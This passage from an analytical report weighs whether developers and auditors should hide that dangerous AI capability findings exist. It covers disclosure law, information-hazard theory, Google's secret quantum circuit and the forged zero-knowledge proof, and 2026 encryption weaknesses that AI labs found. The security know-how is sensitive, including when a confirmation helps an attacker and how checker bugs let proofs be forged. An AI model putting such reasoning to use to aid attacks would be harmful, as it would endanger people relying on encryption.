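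The most detailed American law on the subject is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

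The act also lets developers redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A developer that redacts must describe "the character and justification of the redaction," but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction." It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

That last qualification leaves room for an existence secret. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives serious help with a biological weapon, and believes that announcing this would send attackers to the model. It could argue that public safety requires redacting the result, and that describing the redaction as "a biological finding" would reveal the same thing. It could then write only that it had removed something for public safety. Anthropic's nameless appendix shows what that might look like,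 although Anthropic did not write that report primarily to comply with the law.

The argument has limits. The developer would have to show that the redaction was necessary, which is difficult when its competitors routinely announce such findings. It could not claim that the model had no dangerous capabilities. If it deleted the result without marking the gap, the remaining text might well be misleading, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties for misleading statements. Marking the gap is safer, but it gives readers a strong hint about the result unless the developer marks the same gap for models without dangerous capabilities.

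A developer might find it easier to be vague, because the act asks for a summary of risk assessments, and risk depends on safeguards as well as capabilities. Anthropic, for example, considers the risk from its CB-1 models low because of their filters and other protections. A company that published only "we assessed the risk of biological misuse and consider it low" might satisfy a lenient reading of the act without revealing that the model had crossed a capability threshold.

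A developer can much more easily keep quiet about a model it has not released. It must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Finding a dangerous capability does not by itself count as a safety incident that the developer must report. So a developer could lawfully hide such a finding from the public, though probably not from the state if it uses the model internally and has assessed the risk.

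New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has much the same result. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law closely, and it applies from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, but the shorter deadline makes no difference to a test finding that has harmed nobody.

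The European Union's AI Act relies more on disclosure to the regulator than to the public. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and document what they did. The European Commission's AI Office can see the documents and must protect confidential information in them. The act does not require developers to publish findings of dangerous capabilities.

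A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, and they may redact the report only if national security law requires it. They publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. The summary should include a high-level description of the results, but signatories may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or expose commercial secrets. A signatory could therefore lawfully withhold a finding from the public if it could show that publication wasn't necessary, but ordinarily not from the AI Office.

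| Law | Can a developer hide a finding about a released model from the public? | What about a model it keeps in-house? | What the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only by a necessary redaction, or perhaps a vague summary | Yes | Regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
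| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Documentation of tests and safeguards for marketed models |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if publishing a summary isn't necessary | Generally yes | A nearly unredacted report once the model is on the market |

None of these laws requires a developer to answer a reporter's question about a particular test. Outside its published documents, a developer can refuse to confirm or deny a finding as often as it likes. The publication duties fall on developers, so an outside auditor does not break them by keeping a finding quiet.

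National security secrecy could override even the stricter rules. SB 53 lets a developer make any redactions that federal law requires, and the European code has an exception for national security law. If American officials classified a test result, a developer might have to leave it out of both its public report and the version it sends to European regulators. The United States can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which covers the government's own tests more easily than a company's. A developer that ran the same test itself would find it harder to explain why it couldn't publish the result.

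## The argument that even the existence of a finding is dangerous

When OpenAI announced that Astra might be able to break into well-defended systems, it withheld the steps an attacker could copy. Hardly anyone would object to that. Someone who thinks OpenAI should also have kept quiet about the finding itself needs a longer argument, with five premises:

1. Knowing that a model has a dangerous capability, or that an attack exists, helps people who would misuse it.
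2. The people who know about the finding can keep it secret.
3. The people at risk do not need the warning.
4. The public can bear the loss of accountability.
5. No milder measure would do, such as delaying the announcement or telling only a regulator.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true. If each one independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

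The arithmetic of refusals already casts some doubt on whether people can keep such a secret. The encryption weaknesses that AI labs found in 2026, discussed in the next section, further test that premise and the claim that the people at risk don't need a warning. The section on public accountability covers whether the public can bear the loss, and the section on arrangements between disclosure and silence covers possible milder measures. The first premise, that a bare yes helps attackers, needs testing before the rest, because if it is false there is nothing to hide.

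### Wiener on the atomic bomb

The idea that a finding's existence is itself a valuable secret is at least as old as the Cold War. In "Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy," a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared science to codebreaking. The most important thing a codebreaker can know is that the message isn't gibberish, which is why people who want to frustrate codebreakers mix in meaningless strings of letters.

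Wiener likewise thought that the "largest single item of information" anyone could publish about atomic explosives was that they exist. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer." He concluded that the one secret about the bomb the United States might have kept was that it could be built, and the country had given that away freely.

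The fifty per cent is a guess, and history can't confirm it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, but Soviet spies had supplied much more than the news that a bomb was possible. The United States also couldn't have dropped the bomb on a city without revealing that it worked.

Wiener's views also give little support to anyone who wants more secrecy. He wrote that "there is no Maginot Line of the brain," and he believed that every scientific secret gets out in time and that secrecy did more harm to a country's own research than people realized. During the war, three military projects that couldn't share results each had to solve a kind of equation he had worked on. He estimated that this duplication wasted six months to a year, and probably more.

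A better example of hiding a possibility is from 1940, when the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a chain reaction would need little enough uranium-235 to make a bomb practical. They didn't publish the calculation, although physicists had been openly publishing their latest fission results the year before. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson says he thought of Frisch and Peierls when he heard in early 2026 that Google was about to announce a codebreaking discovery without explaining how it worked.

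### Idea hazards and attention hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an *information hazard* as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards by the form the information takes.

A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, while an *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. One of Bostrom's examples is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. He adds that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to achieve it, which is close to Wiener's point.

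An *attention hazard* is the risk created by drawing attention to something, even if it is already published. An attacker has many possible ways to do harm and has to search for the effective ones. If experts publicly worry more about viruses than about explosives, they narrow that search. Bostrom observes that the better defenders get at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. This is uncomfortable for AI auditors, because their job is to find the worst thing a model can do.

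Redaction deals with data hazards, which are content secrets. A dangerous capability finding is an existence secret only if announcing it creates an idea hazard or an attention hazard. But concealment can create an attention hazard too. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. He cites Spycatcher, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

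Bostrom catalogues these harms but says he isn't trying to establish how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. His catalogue explains how merely confirming that a hazard exists could help an attacker, but not whether it does in practice. The Google announcement is the most instructive recent case because its researchers tried to announce that an attack existed without revealing anything about how it worked.

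### What Google proved

In March 2026 Google announced that it had found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography with fewer computing resources. This cryptography protects Bitcoin, web traffic and electronic passports, among other things. A bitcoin owner has a private key, which is a secret number, and a public key calculated from it. An ordinary computer can do that calculation easily but can't feasibly run it backward. A large enough quantum computer could, using an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994, and whoever controlled the computer could then spend other people's bitcoin.

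Nobody has a machine that large. Engineers measure its size in logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory. Google's version of the attack needs more than a thousand, and the record in July 2026 was just under 100, according to Bischoff's Scientific American article *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*. The other main resource the attack needs is Toffoli gates, elementary operations whose number largely determines how long it takes. The earlier design with the fewest Toffoli gates used about 200 million of them and roughly twice as many qubits as Google's.

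In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) published new estimates of the computing resources an attack would need, but withheld the circuit, the sequence of operations behind those estimates. They feared that if people overestimated the resources needed, they would put off moving to quantum-resistant cryptography, which takes years. But they also thought a detailed blueprint might help attackers, and nobody can fix this weakness in a few months as a company might fix a software bug. Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, that they had "engaged with the U.S. government," and urged other research teams to follow their example.

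An unsupported claim would have caused a different problem, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence and even a false report that quantum computers were about to break Bitcoin could do damage. The researchers therefore published a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Google proved only that it had a circuit for point addition, which combines two points on the curve into a third, not that it could break Bitcoin. Most of the attack consists of these additions. Google's researchers wrote a program that takes a secret circuit and computes a hash of it, the same kind of short code that Charles Hoskinson posted. The program uses the circuit to generate 9,024 pseudo-random test inputs, so the researchers couldn't pick inputs they knew their circuit would handle. It then simulates the circuit on every input,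 checks the answers and counts the qubits and gates. The zero-knowledge proof lets anyone confirm that a circuit with the published hash passed, without seeing the circuit.

If the circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99 to the power of 9,024, or about 1 in 2 to the power of 130. Since it passed, readers can be confident that it is right on at least 99% of inputs. Any remaining errors are acceptable, because they would make the whole attack fail at most 1% of the time.

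Google used a formula and methods other researchers had already published to calculate the resources needed for the whole attack, but did not prove that total directly. The attack takes 28 point additions, each of which also needs about 197,000 gates for table lookups. The lookups add 16 qubits to the total.

### The forged proof

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of something impossible. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how the company's researchers looked for mistakes in Google's program instead of trying to design a better circuit.

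The program didn't check that every operation in a circuit had a valid code. Some invalid codes made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also allowed a circuit to use one qubit as both the input and the output of a gate, which reset the qubit to zero. A real quantum gate can't do that, because its effects have to be reversible. With both tricks, Trail of Bits produced a proof that its circuit could do a point addition with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The circuit actually used about six million, but Google's unpatched code accepted the proof.

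The bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims, and Google fixed them. But anyone who relied on the proof in those first two weeks was relying on a check that a clever forger could pass. Trail of Bits concluded that a zero-knowledge proof doesn't remove the need for trust. People who once had to trust quantum physicists now also have to trust programmers and cryptographers. Google deserves some credit for publishing its checking program with good instructions, which let Trail of Bits find the bugs.

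### Schrottenloher's reconstruction

The forgery revealed nothing about Google's circuit. The circuit stayed secret until the beginning of June, when André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published his own circuit with similar resource requirements in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). He also released his code, so anyone can inspect the design. About two months passed between the announcement and the reconstruction, though Bischoff writes that Google's algorithm stayed secret for "only a few days."

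Both teams offered one version that saves qubits and another that saves gates. The figures for the whole attack come from the same formula.

| Circuit | Qubits, one point addition | Toffoli gates, one point addition | Qubits, whole attack | Toffoli gates, whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 1,191 | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 1,208 | 72 million |
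| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 1,441 | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 1,462 | 58 million |

Google's announcement rounded its totals up to 1,200 qubits with 90 million gates, or 1,450 qubits with 70 million gates. Schrottenloher's circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly 10% fewer gates.

The part of a point addition that uses the most resources is a multiplication that overwrites one of its inputs. Schrottenloher's circuit first runs Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest common divisor of two numbers, and records the algorithm's choices as a string of bits. A second stage replays those choices on another pair of numbers to produce the product. This saves space because the circuit never has to hold both pairs at once.

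He took this idea from *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025), which Google's researchers had published in October 2025. Four of those researchers also worked on the March announcement. The paper described the idea for a different quantum algorithm, but according to its abstract, the improvements also apply to Shor's algorithm for the discrete logarithm, the type of problem that protects elliptic curve keys.

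### Gidney's case against secrecy

Craig Gidney, one of those four, had found the better point addition circuit about a year before Schrottenloher published his. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) says he had meant to publish it as usual, but there was "pushback on the wisdom of publishing," and the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. The team knew that readers could work out the circuit from the earlier paper, and did not expect the secret to last the year. Gidney also gives three reasons why he would expect this kind of secrecy to fail even without such a leak.

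His first reason is the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something makes more people look for it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thinks wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Google's paper did attract more people. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest to improve the point addition circuit, and Gidney says the contest was a direct consequence of the announcement. More than a hundred people took part, many using AI agents to propose and test changes.

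By July 26 the contest's best circuit used 1,151 qubits and about 1.3 million Toffoli gates. The product of the two numbers, a rough measure of the computing resources needed, was less than half of Google's. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the contest's rules let the circuit treat one of the two points as ordinary data, while the real attack has to select that point within the quantum computation. Long and colleagues built a version that meets this requirement with 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, and its product is still about a third lower than Google's.

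Google's zero-knowledge proof helped the contestants. According to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization*, they checked their circuits with the program that Google had written for the proof. The program gave AI agents a fast, reliable way to score changes, so they could try thousands. Justin Drake, a cryptocurrency researcher and co-author of the Google paper, called the decision to withhold the circuit "academic censorship with ZK."

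Gidney's second reason is the same as Wiener's, that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it. Gidney gives the example of George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

The third is rubber-hose cryptanalysis, cryptographers' term for beating someone until they reveal a secret. Publishing a zero-knowledge proof keeps the solution secret but reveals to violent people who has it. Gidney thinks publishing such a proof would be idiotic if machines capable of the attack already existed and only you knew how to carry it out with far fewer resources.

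Gidney concludes that researchers "should just publish openly," but his reasons don't fully support this. They are objections to announcing a discovery while hiding the method, and staying silent would also avoid the problems he describes. If Google had never mentioned its circuit, it would have attracted no crowd, told nobody that a solution existed and given nobody a reason to threaten its staff. To justify openness over silence, Gidney also needs the claim at the start of his post that defenders have to know what resources attacks require, which belongs to the third premise.

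### How much the announcement gave away

The sequence of events offers some support for the first premise. The key idea was in print for five months before Google's announcement, but nobody outside Google published its application to elliptic curves until Schrottenloher did so two months after the announcement. That is what one would expect if knowing that a better circuit existed and was worth finding helped Schrottenloher find it.

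But Google disclosed much more than the circuit's existence. It gave the exact number of qubits, which let outsiders draw inferences about the design. Trail of Bits, without seeing any part of the circuit, pointed out that one well-known family of designs needs 512 extra qubits to keep a division step reversible, so a circuit of that kind as small as Google's must avoid needing them. Ivezic (2026), a consultant on quantum security, argues in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that publishing the circuit's resource requirements while trying to conceal its design was a contradiction.

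Google also put its name on the work, so readers knew whose earlier papers to study. Its paper disclosed the attack's overall structure, including how it groups many point additions into a few larger ones. The researchers reasonably considered these details unsurprising, since most recent work used the same methods, but the details still let readers rule out some alternatives.

Schrottenloher might have found the circuit anyway. He was already a specialist and had helped design another attack on elliptic curves that used even fewer qubits but far more gates. Others were making progress too. Trail of Bits drew on a paper about saving qubits that Han Luo and four colleagues released within days of Google's announcement, so Luo's group must have started work before it. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026), by the same group, brought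 the number of qubits down to 835.

A cleaner test would be an anonymous announcement that an attack existed that needed far fewer resources, with no figures and no earlier papers to consult. People would probably have taken longer to rediscover the method, but nobody can say how much longer. The Google case therefore shows that people can rebuild a hidden method from its exact resource requirements and its inventors' earlier work, which is a weaker conclusion than Wiener's.

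### When a yes would change what an attacker does

Confirming that a dangerous capability exists helps an attacker only if he didn't already assume it existed and can act on the knowledge. Suppose he thinks the capability exists with probability p, and that he could exploit it with probability s if it did. A rational attacker tries if p × s is greater than the cost of trying divided by the value of success. Truthful confirmation raises p to 1, so it changes his decision only when that ratio lies between p × s and s.

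Suppose the effort of trying is worth a fifth as much to an attacker as success, so he should try only if his chance of success is above 20%. If he is sure of his skills but thinks there is only a 5% chance that the capability exists, he won't try unless someone confirms it. If he already thinks the chance is 60%, he will try without confirmation. And if he has only a 10% chance of succeeding even when the capability exists, he shouldn't try even after confirmation. Real attackers don't calculate this precisely, and confirmation can also reduce the effort required by showing them where to look. But the formula explains why the same announcement can be harmless about one model and dangerous about another.

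Consider four findings an AI auditor might make.

| Hypothetical finding | What attackers probably assume already | What a yes adds |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model, which anyone can download, gives serious help with a biological weapon | It might, and they can test it themselves | Which of many models deserves their effort |
| An unreleased model can break into well-defended systems | Leading developers have stronger models than they sell | Whom to rob, and that the theft would pay |
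| A model has discovered a new method of attack | That no such method exists, or nothing at all | That the method exists and is worth looking for |
| A model has a capability that rivals have announced in theirs | That it does, or soon will | Very little |

The first premise is close to false when rivals have already announced the same capability. After OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, an attacker would not be very surprised to learn that another leading developer's model had reached a similar level. The news might help him if the second model had weaker safeguards, because he would know which one to use. Otherwise, silence would mainly keep customers and regulators from comparing the two companies.

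With an open-weight model, attackers already have the model and can remove its safeguards, but they may lack the patience to find out what it can do. An auditor may discover an ability that a lone attacker would have given up looking for, and confirming that a finding exists would encourage the attacker to keep looking. This is an attention hazard, and it shrinks as other people test the same model and publish what they find. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stays silent until a problem is fixed, but an auditor following that rule would have to stay silent indefinitely, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

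An unreleased model raises Gidney's worry about the rubber hose. Few criminals could steal a model from a well-guarded company, so for most of them s is close to zero. Foreign intelligence services have a better chance, but they are presumably already interested in OpenAI and Anthropic. They would learn more from a yes about a small company that nobody had thought worth stealing from, just as a yellow mark could draw a saboteur's attention to one nuclear plant among dozens. The auditor would have good reason to keep quiet about such a company at least until it had improved its security.

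A new method of attack is the most dangerous of the four to confirm, because an attacker who rediscovers it doesn't need the model, and he may have AI agents to help him look. Confirmation helps him most when experts had believed that no such method existed, since they would have had little reason to look for one. Confirming Google's circuit revealed less, because researchers had been reducing the resources needed for quantum attacks for years, and most of them would have guessed that someone would do so again.

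How much a confirmation helps an attacker also depends on its wording. An attacker who reads "Our model found a serious weakness in some widely used software" still has nearly everything left to search. Naming the program narrows the search a great deal, and naming the component narrows it further, even if the auditor redacts every step of the attack. An auditor could therefore disclose that a model had discovered a new kind of attack without revealing much, as long as the description stayed vague. That becomes difficult when people need to know which product to stop using to protect themselves.

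## The encryption weaknesses found by AI labs in 2026

On December 2, 2026, US officials warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption already in use, but would not name the encryption. The people who knew had kept quiet since the summer. The argument for concealment assumes that people can keep such a finding secret and that those at risk don't need the warning, and this episode tests both assumptions.

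The companies had produced two unrelated sets of results. Anthropic published papers on *lattice cryptography*, a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in older encryption, but they have not published those findings. For several days the public knew much more about the lattice papers, and people could easily mistake a reassurance about those papers for one that covered both sets of results.

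### Private reports and public rumors

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the unpublished weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and the companies promptly told the US government, according to a joint statement they issued later (Anthropic, 2026). VandeHei dates the private talks to the summer and reports that Google took part to a lesser extent. By his account, the companies told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies haven't confirmed that estimate.

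By late November rumors were spreading, and readers of Scott Aaronson's blog asked him about them. He later recounted answering that he had heard meowing from a bag and was "almost certain that a cat is in there." He had also heard that the bag held venomous snakes and live Ebola, and didn't know how much of that to believe. The cat stood for Anthropic's main lattice paper, and the snakes for an immediate danger to current encryption, about which he had heard only rumors he couldn't trace.

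A Financial Times newsletter called Aaronson's post "very annoying," and one critic demanded that his university fire him. Aaronson wrote on November 30 that his crime was to have "refused to lie." He says he has spent 21 years answering every question on his blog as openly as he can. A sudden refusal to answer would therefore have suggested that there was something to hide.

Over the last weekend of November, the rumors came to focus on RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that an Anthropic engineer shared a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 experts. The linked page was for a statement the panel had not yet published, so anyone who opened it learned that a statement was coming. Elon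 Musk wrote that a few people had told him a lab might have cracked RSA.

On Monday, November 30, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency announced it was "intensively reviewing" the claim about RSA-2048. A careful agency would review such a claim even if it thought it was probably false, but Tangermann's headline presented the review as a warning that RSA may have been cracked. Nobody has since published evidence that a lab broke RSA-2048.

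If the rumor was false, the companies could have denied it, but any later "no comment" about another kind of encryption would have looked like confirmation of a weakness.

### The lattice papers of November 30

Anthropic published its lattice papers the same Monday. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind the new encryption standards. The algorithm runs in *quasi-polynomial* time, which means the time needed to break a key grows faster than any fixed power of the key's length but much more slowly than exponentially. Encryption designers want attacks to take exponential time, or close to it, so that a slightly longer key makes an attack far harder.

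The attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Aaronson added that it seemed too slow to be practical even on one, and that current systems apparently don't rely on this encryption alone. Anthropic wrote that the results have no practical consequences for today's security but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices." In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) writes that the review panel found the work interesting but no threat to encryption in use.

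That day, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet" (quoted in int08h, 2026, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*). The fields he warned about included lattices as well as factoring and discrete logarithms, the problems behind RSA and elliptic curve cryptography.

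### Two warnings on one day

On December 2 the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the federal cybersecurity and infrastructure agency jointly announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use." They judged the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." In a separate release the same day, the NSA wrote that the discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing," presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two judgments, according to a secondary account, The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

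The two statements are compatible if read closely, and the NSA put its name to both. The three agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread, so it could still be widespread in a few years, or immediate for a few targets. The NSA's phrase "significant threat" also covered both the new discoveries and the older worry about quantum computers.

The audiences differed too. The NSA was advising people who run systems that hold classified information. It warned them that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to decrypt later, and that some equipment is difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A weakness that nobody can exploit until 2031 is no immediate threat to a bank login whose owner will have changed the password by then, but it is a significant threat to a message that must stay secret until 2045. Officials could have explained this in a sentence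 but didn't, and *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) describes the resulting confusion.

### Reassurances about the wrong results

When Anthropic published its lattice papers, security experts criticized the announcement, saying that useful quantum computers are still years away and that RSA was unaffected. This was correct as a comment on the lattice papers, but it came just after a rumor about RSA, and someone who had spent the weekend worrying about that rumor could easily have taken it as a denial.

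The NSA's warning two days later made the confusion worse. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the NSA's push followed Anthropic's lattice disclosures and repeated Anthropic's assurance that its method was not a practical break. A reader would have concluded that the NSA was worried about the lattice papers and that Anthropic had already explained why there was little to fear.

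Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, were more careful, writing that it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's papers. They pointed out two signs that it might not. The NSA had written of "companies," plural, and its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. The agency would be unlikely to urge everyone to adopt those standards quickly if it were alarmed by a weakness in lattices.

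Late on December 3, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, wrote that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian observes that this assessment seems to cover only the published papers. NIST also urged organizations to replace the older encryption quickly, but it named no algorithms and gave no view on the private disclosures.

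The same day, the Financial Times reported that the unpublished findings had prompted the government's warning. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, told the paper that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms currently in use. This made a foreign official the first to distinguish the two sets of results clearly and on the record. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse also saw no immediate threat.

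### The reported request to pause research

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the request came before the rumors about RSA, and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it. VandeHei also reported a request and attributed it partly to fear that China might steal the work. He didn't know whether all the companies had complied.

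On December 8 the NSA disputed the two news reports, which were based on unnamed sources, according to Barrett. Chen's instruction to OpenAI's staff would fit a government request, but the company could also have decided on its own that the work was too risky.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI admitted

The companies issued their joint statement on December 5, three days after the government's warning. They confirmed that the warning referred to their discoveries and that they had consulted officials on "what to disclose and when."

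| Question | What the companies wrote |
|---|---|
| Do the weaknesses exist? | Yes, in the underlying mathematics, and they always have |
| Do they affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No |
| Do they have anything to do with the lattice papers? | No |
| Is the public in danger? | Not immediately |
| When did researchers find them? | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld |
| How do the attacks work? | Withheld |
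| Which algorithms are weak? | No answer |
| Does an attacker need a quantum computer? | No answer |
| Did the NSA ask for a pause? | No answer |

The companies said they were withholding their methods and exact dates. They also left out the names of the algorithms, which were what most people wanted to know, without acknowledging the omission. They defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Meanwhile, they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

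### Bitcoin and the new deadlines

Bitcoin's owners authorize payments with elliptic curve signatures, so they had particular reason to worry. By December 3 bitcoin had reached a two-year low, according to the headline on Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, a report for The Next Web. The Rupture Brief, citing Bitcoin Magazine, gives a closing price near $59,600 on December 1. After the joint statement came out on December 5, the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes, then fell back to about $43,200 by mid-afternoon, more than a quarter below its level before the warning. Other news may have contributed to the fall over the week, but the three-minute jump was almost certainly a response to the statement. Traders may have sold again once they noticed that the statement didn't rule out a weakness in elliptic curves.

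The effect on plans to replace encryption will probably last longer. Governments and companies were already moving to *post-quantum cryptography*, which uses mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve quickly. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reported that a June executive order had given operators of the most important government systems until the end of 2030 to change how they exchange keys and until the end of 2031 to change how they sign data. Google had set itself a target of 2029.

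Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and critical systems are due to finish sooner. NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the older standards. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the government's call the day it came out.

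The two labs, which know what the weaknesses are, have set a new deadline to do several years' work in months. This suggests that they take the danger more seriously than "not an immediate threat" might imply. But they are also unusually attractive targets for spies, so a hospital or a school may not need to move as fast.

### What the silence gained and what it cost

If the private talks began in the summer, officials and companies kept the secret for between ten weeks and a little over five months. The secrecy gave the government time to prepare guidance and arrange support, but it also kept other researchers from learning that there were weaknesses to find. The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, though they haven't given dates.

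That last benefit was probably short-lived, because two companies had separately made discoveries of this kind within a few months. The problems behind RSA and elliptic curves are famous, and a foreign lab with a strong enough model could think of trying them without a public announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI came close to conceding this when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs." No attack using the weaknesses is publicly known, but anyone who could read other people's encrypted messages would try to hide it.

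Defenders lost time, and every month of delay added a month of messages that an adversary could record and decrypt later. The NSA's release warned that organizations buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection might have to replace the hardware. Anyone who bought such equipment in October did not know about a reason for caution that the NSA already had. The June order and Google's March announcement about quantum attacks had given buyers other, public reasons for caution, but the new discoveries made the matter more urgent.

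The public evidence was also misleading for two days. On November 30 people could read about a possible weakness in the new encryption, but only rumors about the old. Aaronson wrote that some of the main post-quantum methods were "not really 'post-quantum' at all" and expected the field to fall back on others. Someone planning an expensive switch to the new encryption might reasonably have postponed it, which was the opposite of what the NSA wanted. Anthropic's lattice papers were accurate, but publishing them while the other weaknesses stayed secret made the older encryption look better than it was.

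Soghoian fears that organizations will now rush the change, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000. He cites a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the havoc network changes can cause. Any warning, however early, would have caused some of this disruption. But an announcement in September would have given organizations a few more months to plan, and they wouldn't have first heard about the problem from a rumor about RSA.

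He also asks whether the NSA had known about the weaknesses long before the companies did and kept them for its own spying. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but a British official might not know everything the NSA's mathematicians had done.

### What outsiders inferred from the partial admission

After December 2, outsiders tried to work out the missing names. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies, but suggested that 3,072-bit RSA might do as a stopgap. Within hours, Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought," while RSA might be fine for now. But Matishak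 and Martin point out that none of the listed methods is approved for national security systems, so the agency may have been repeating its existing rules.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, gave broader advice. In posts collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and that people should assume the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. This advice is safer for defenders than Valsorda's shorter list and reveals less about which algorithm is weak.

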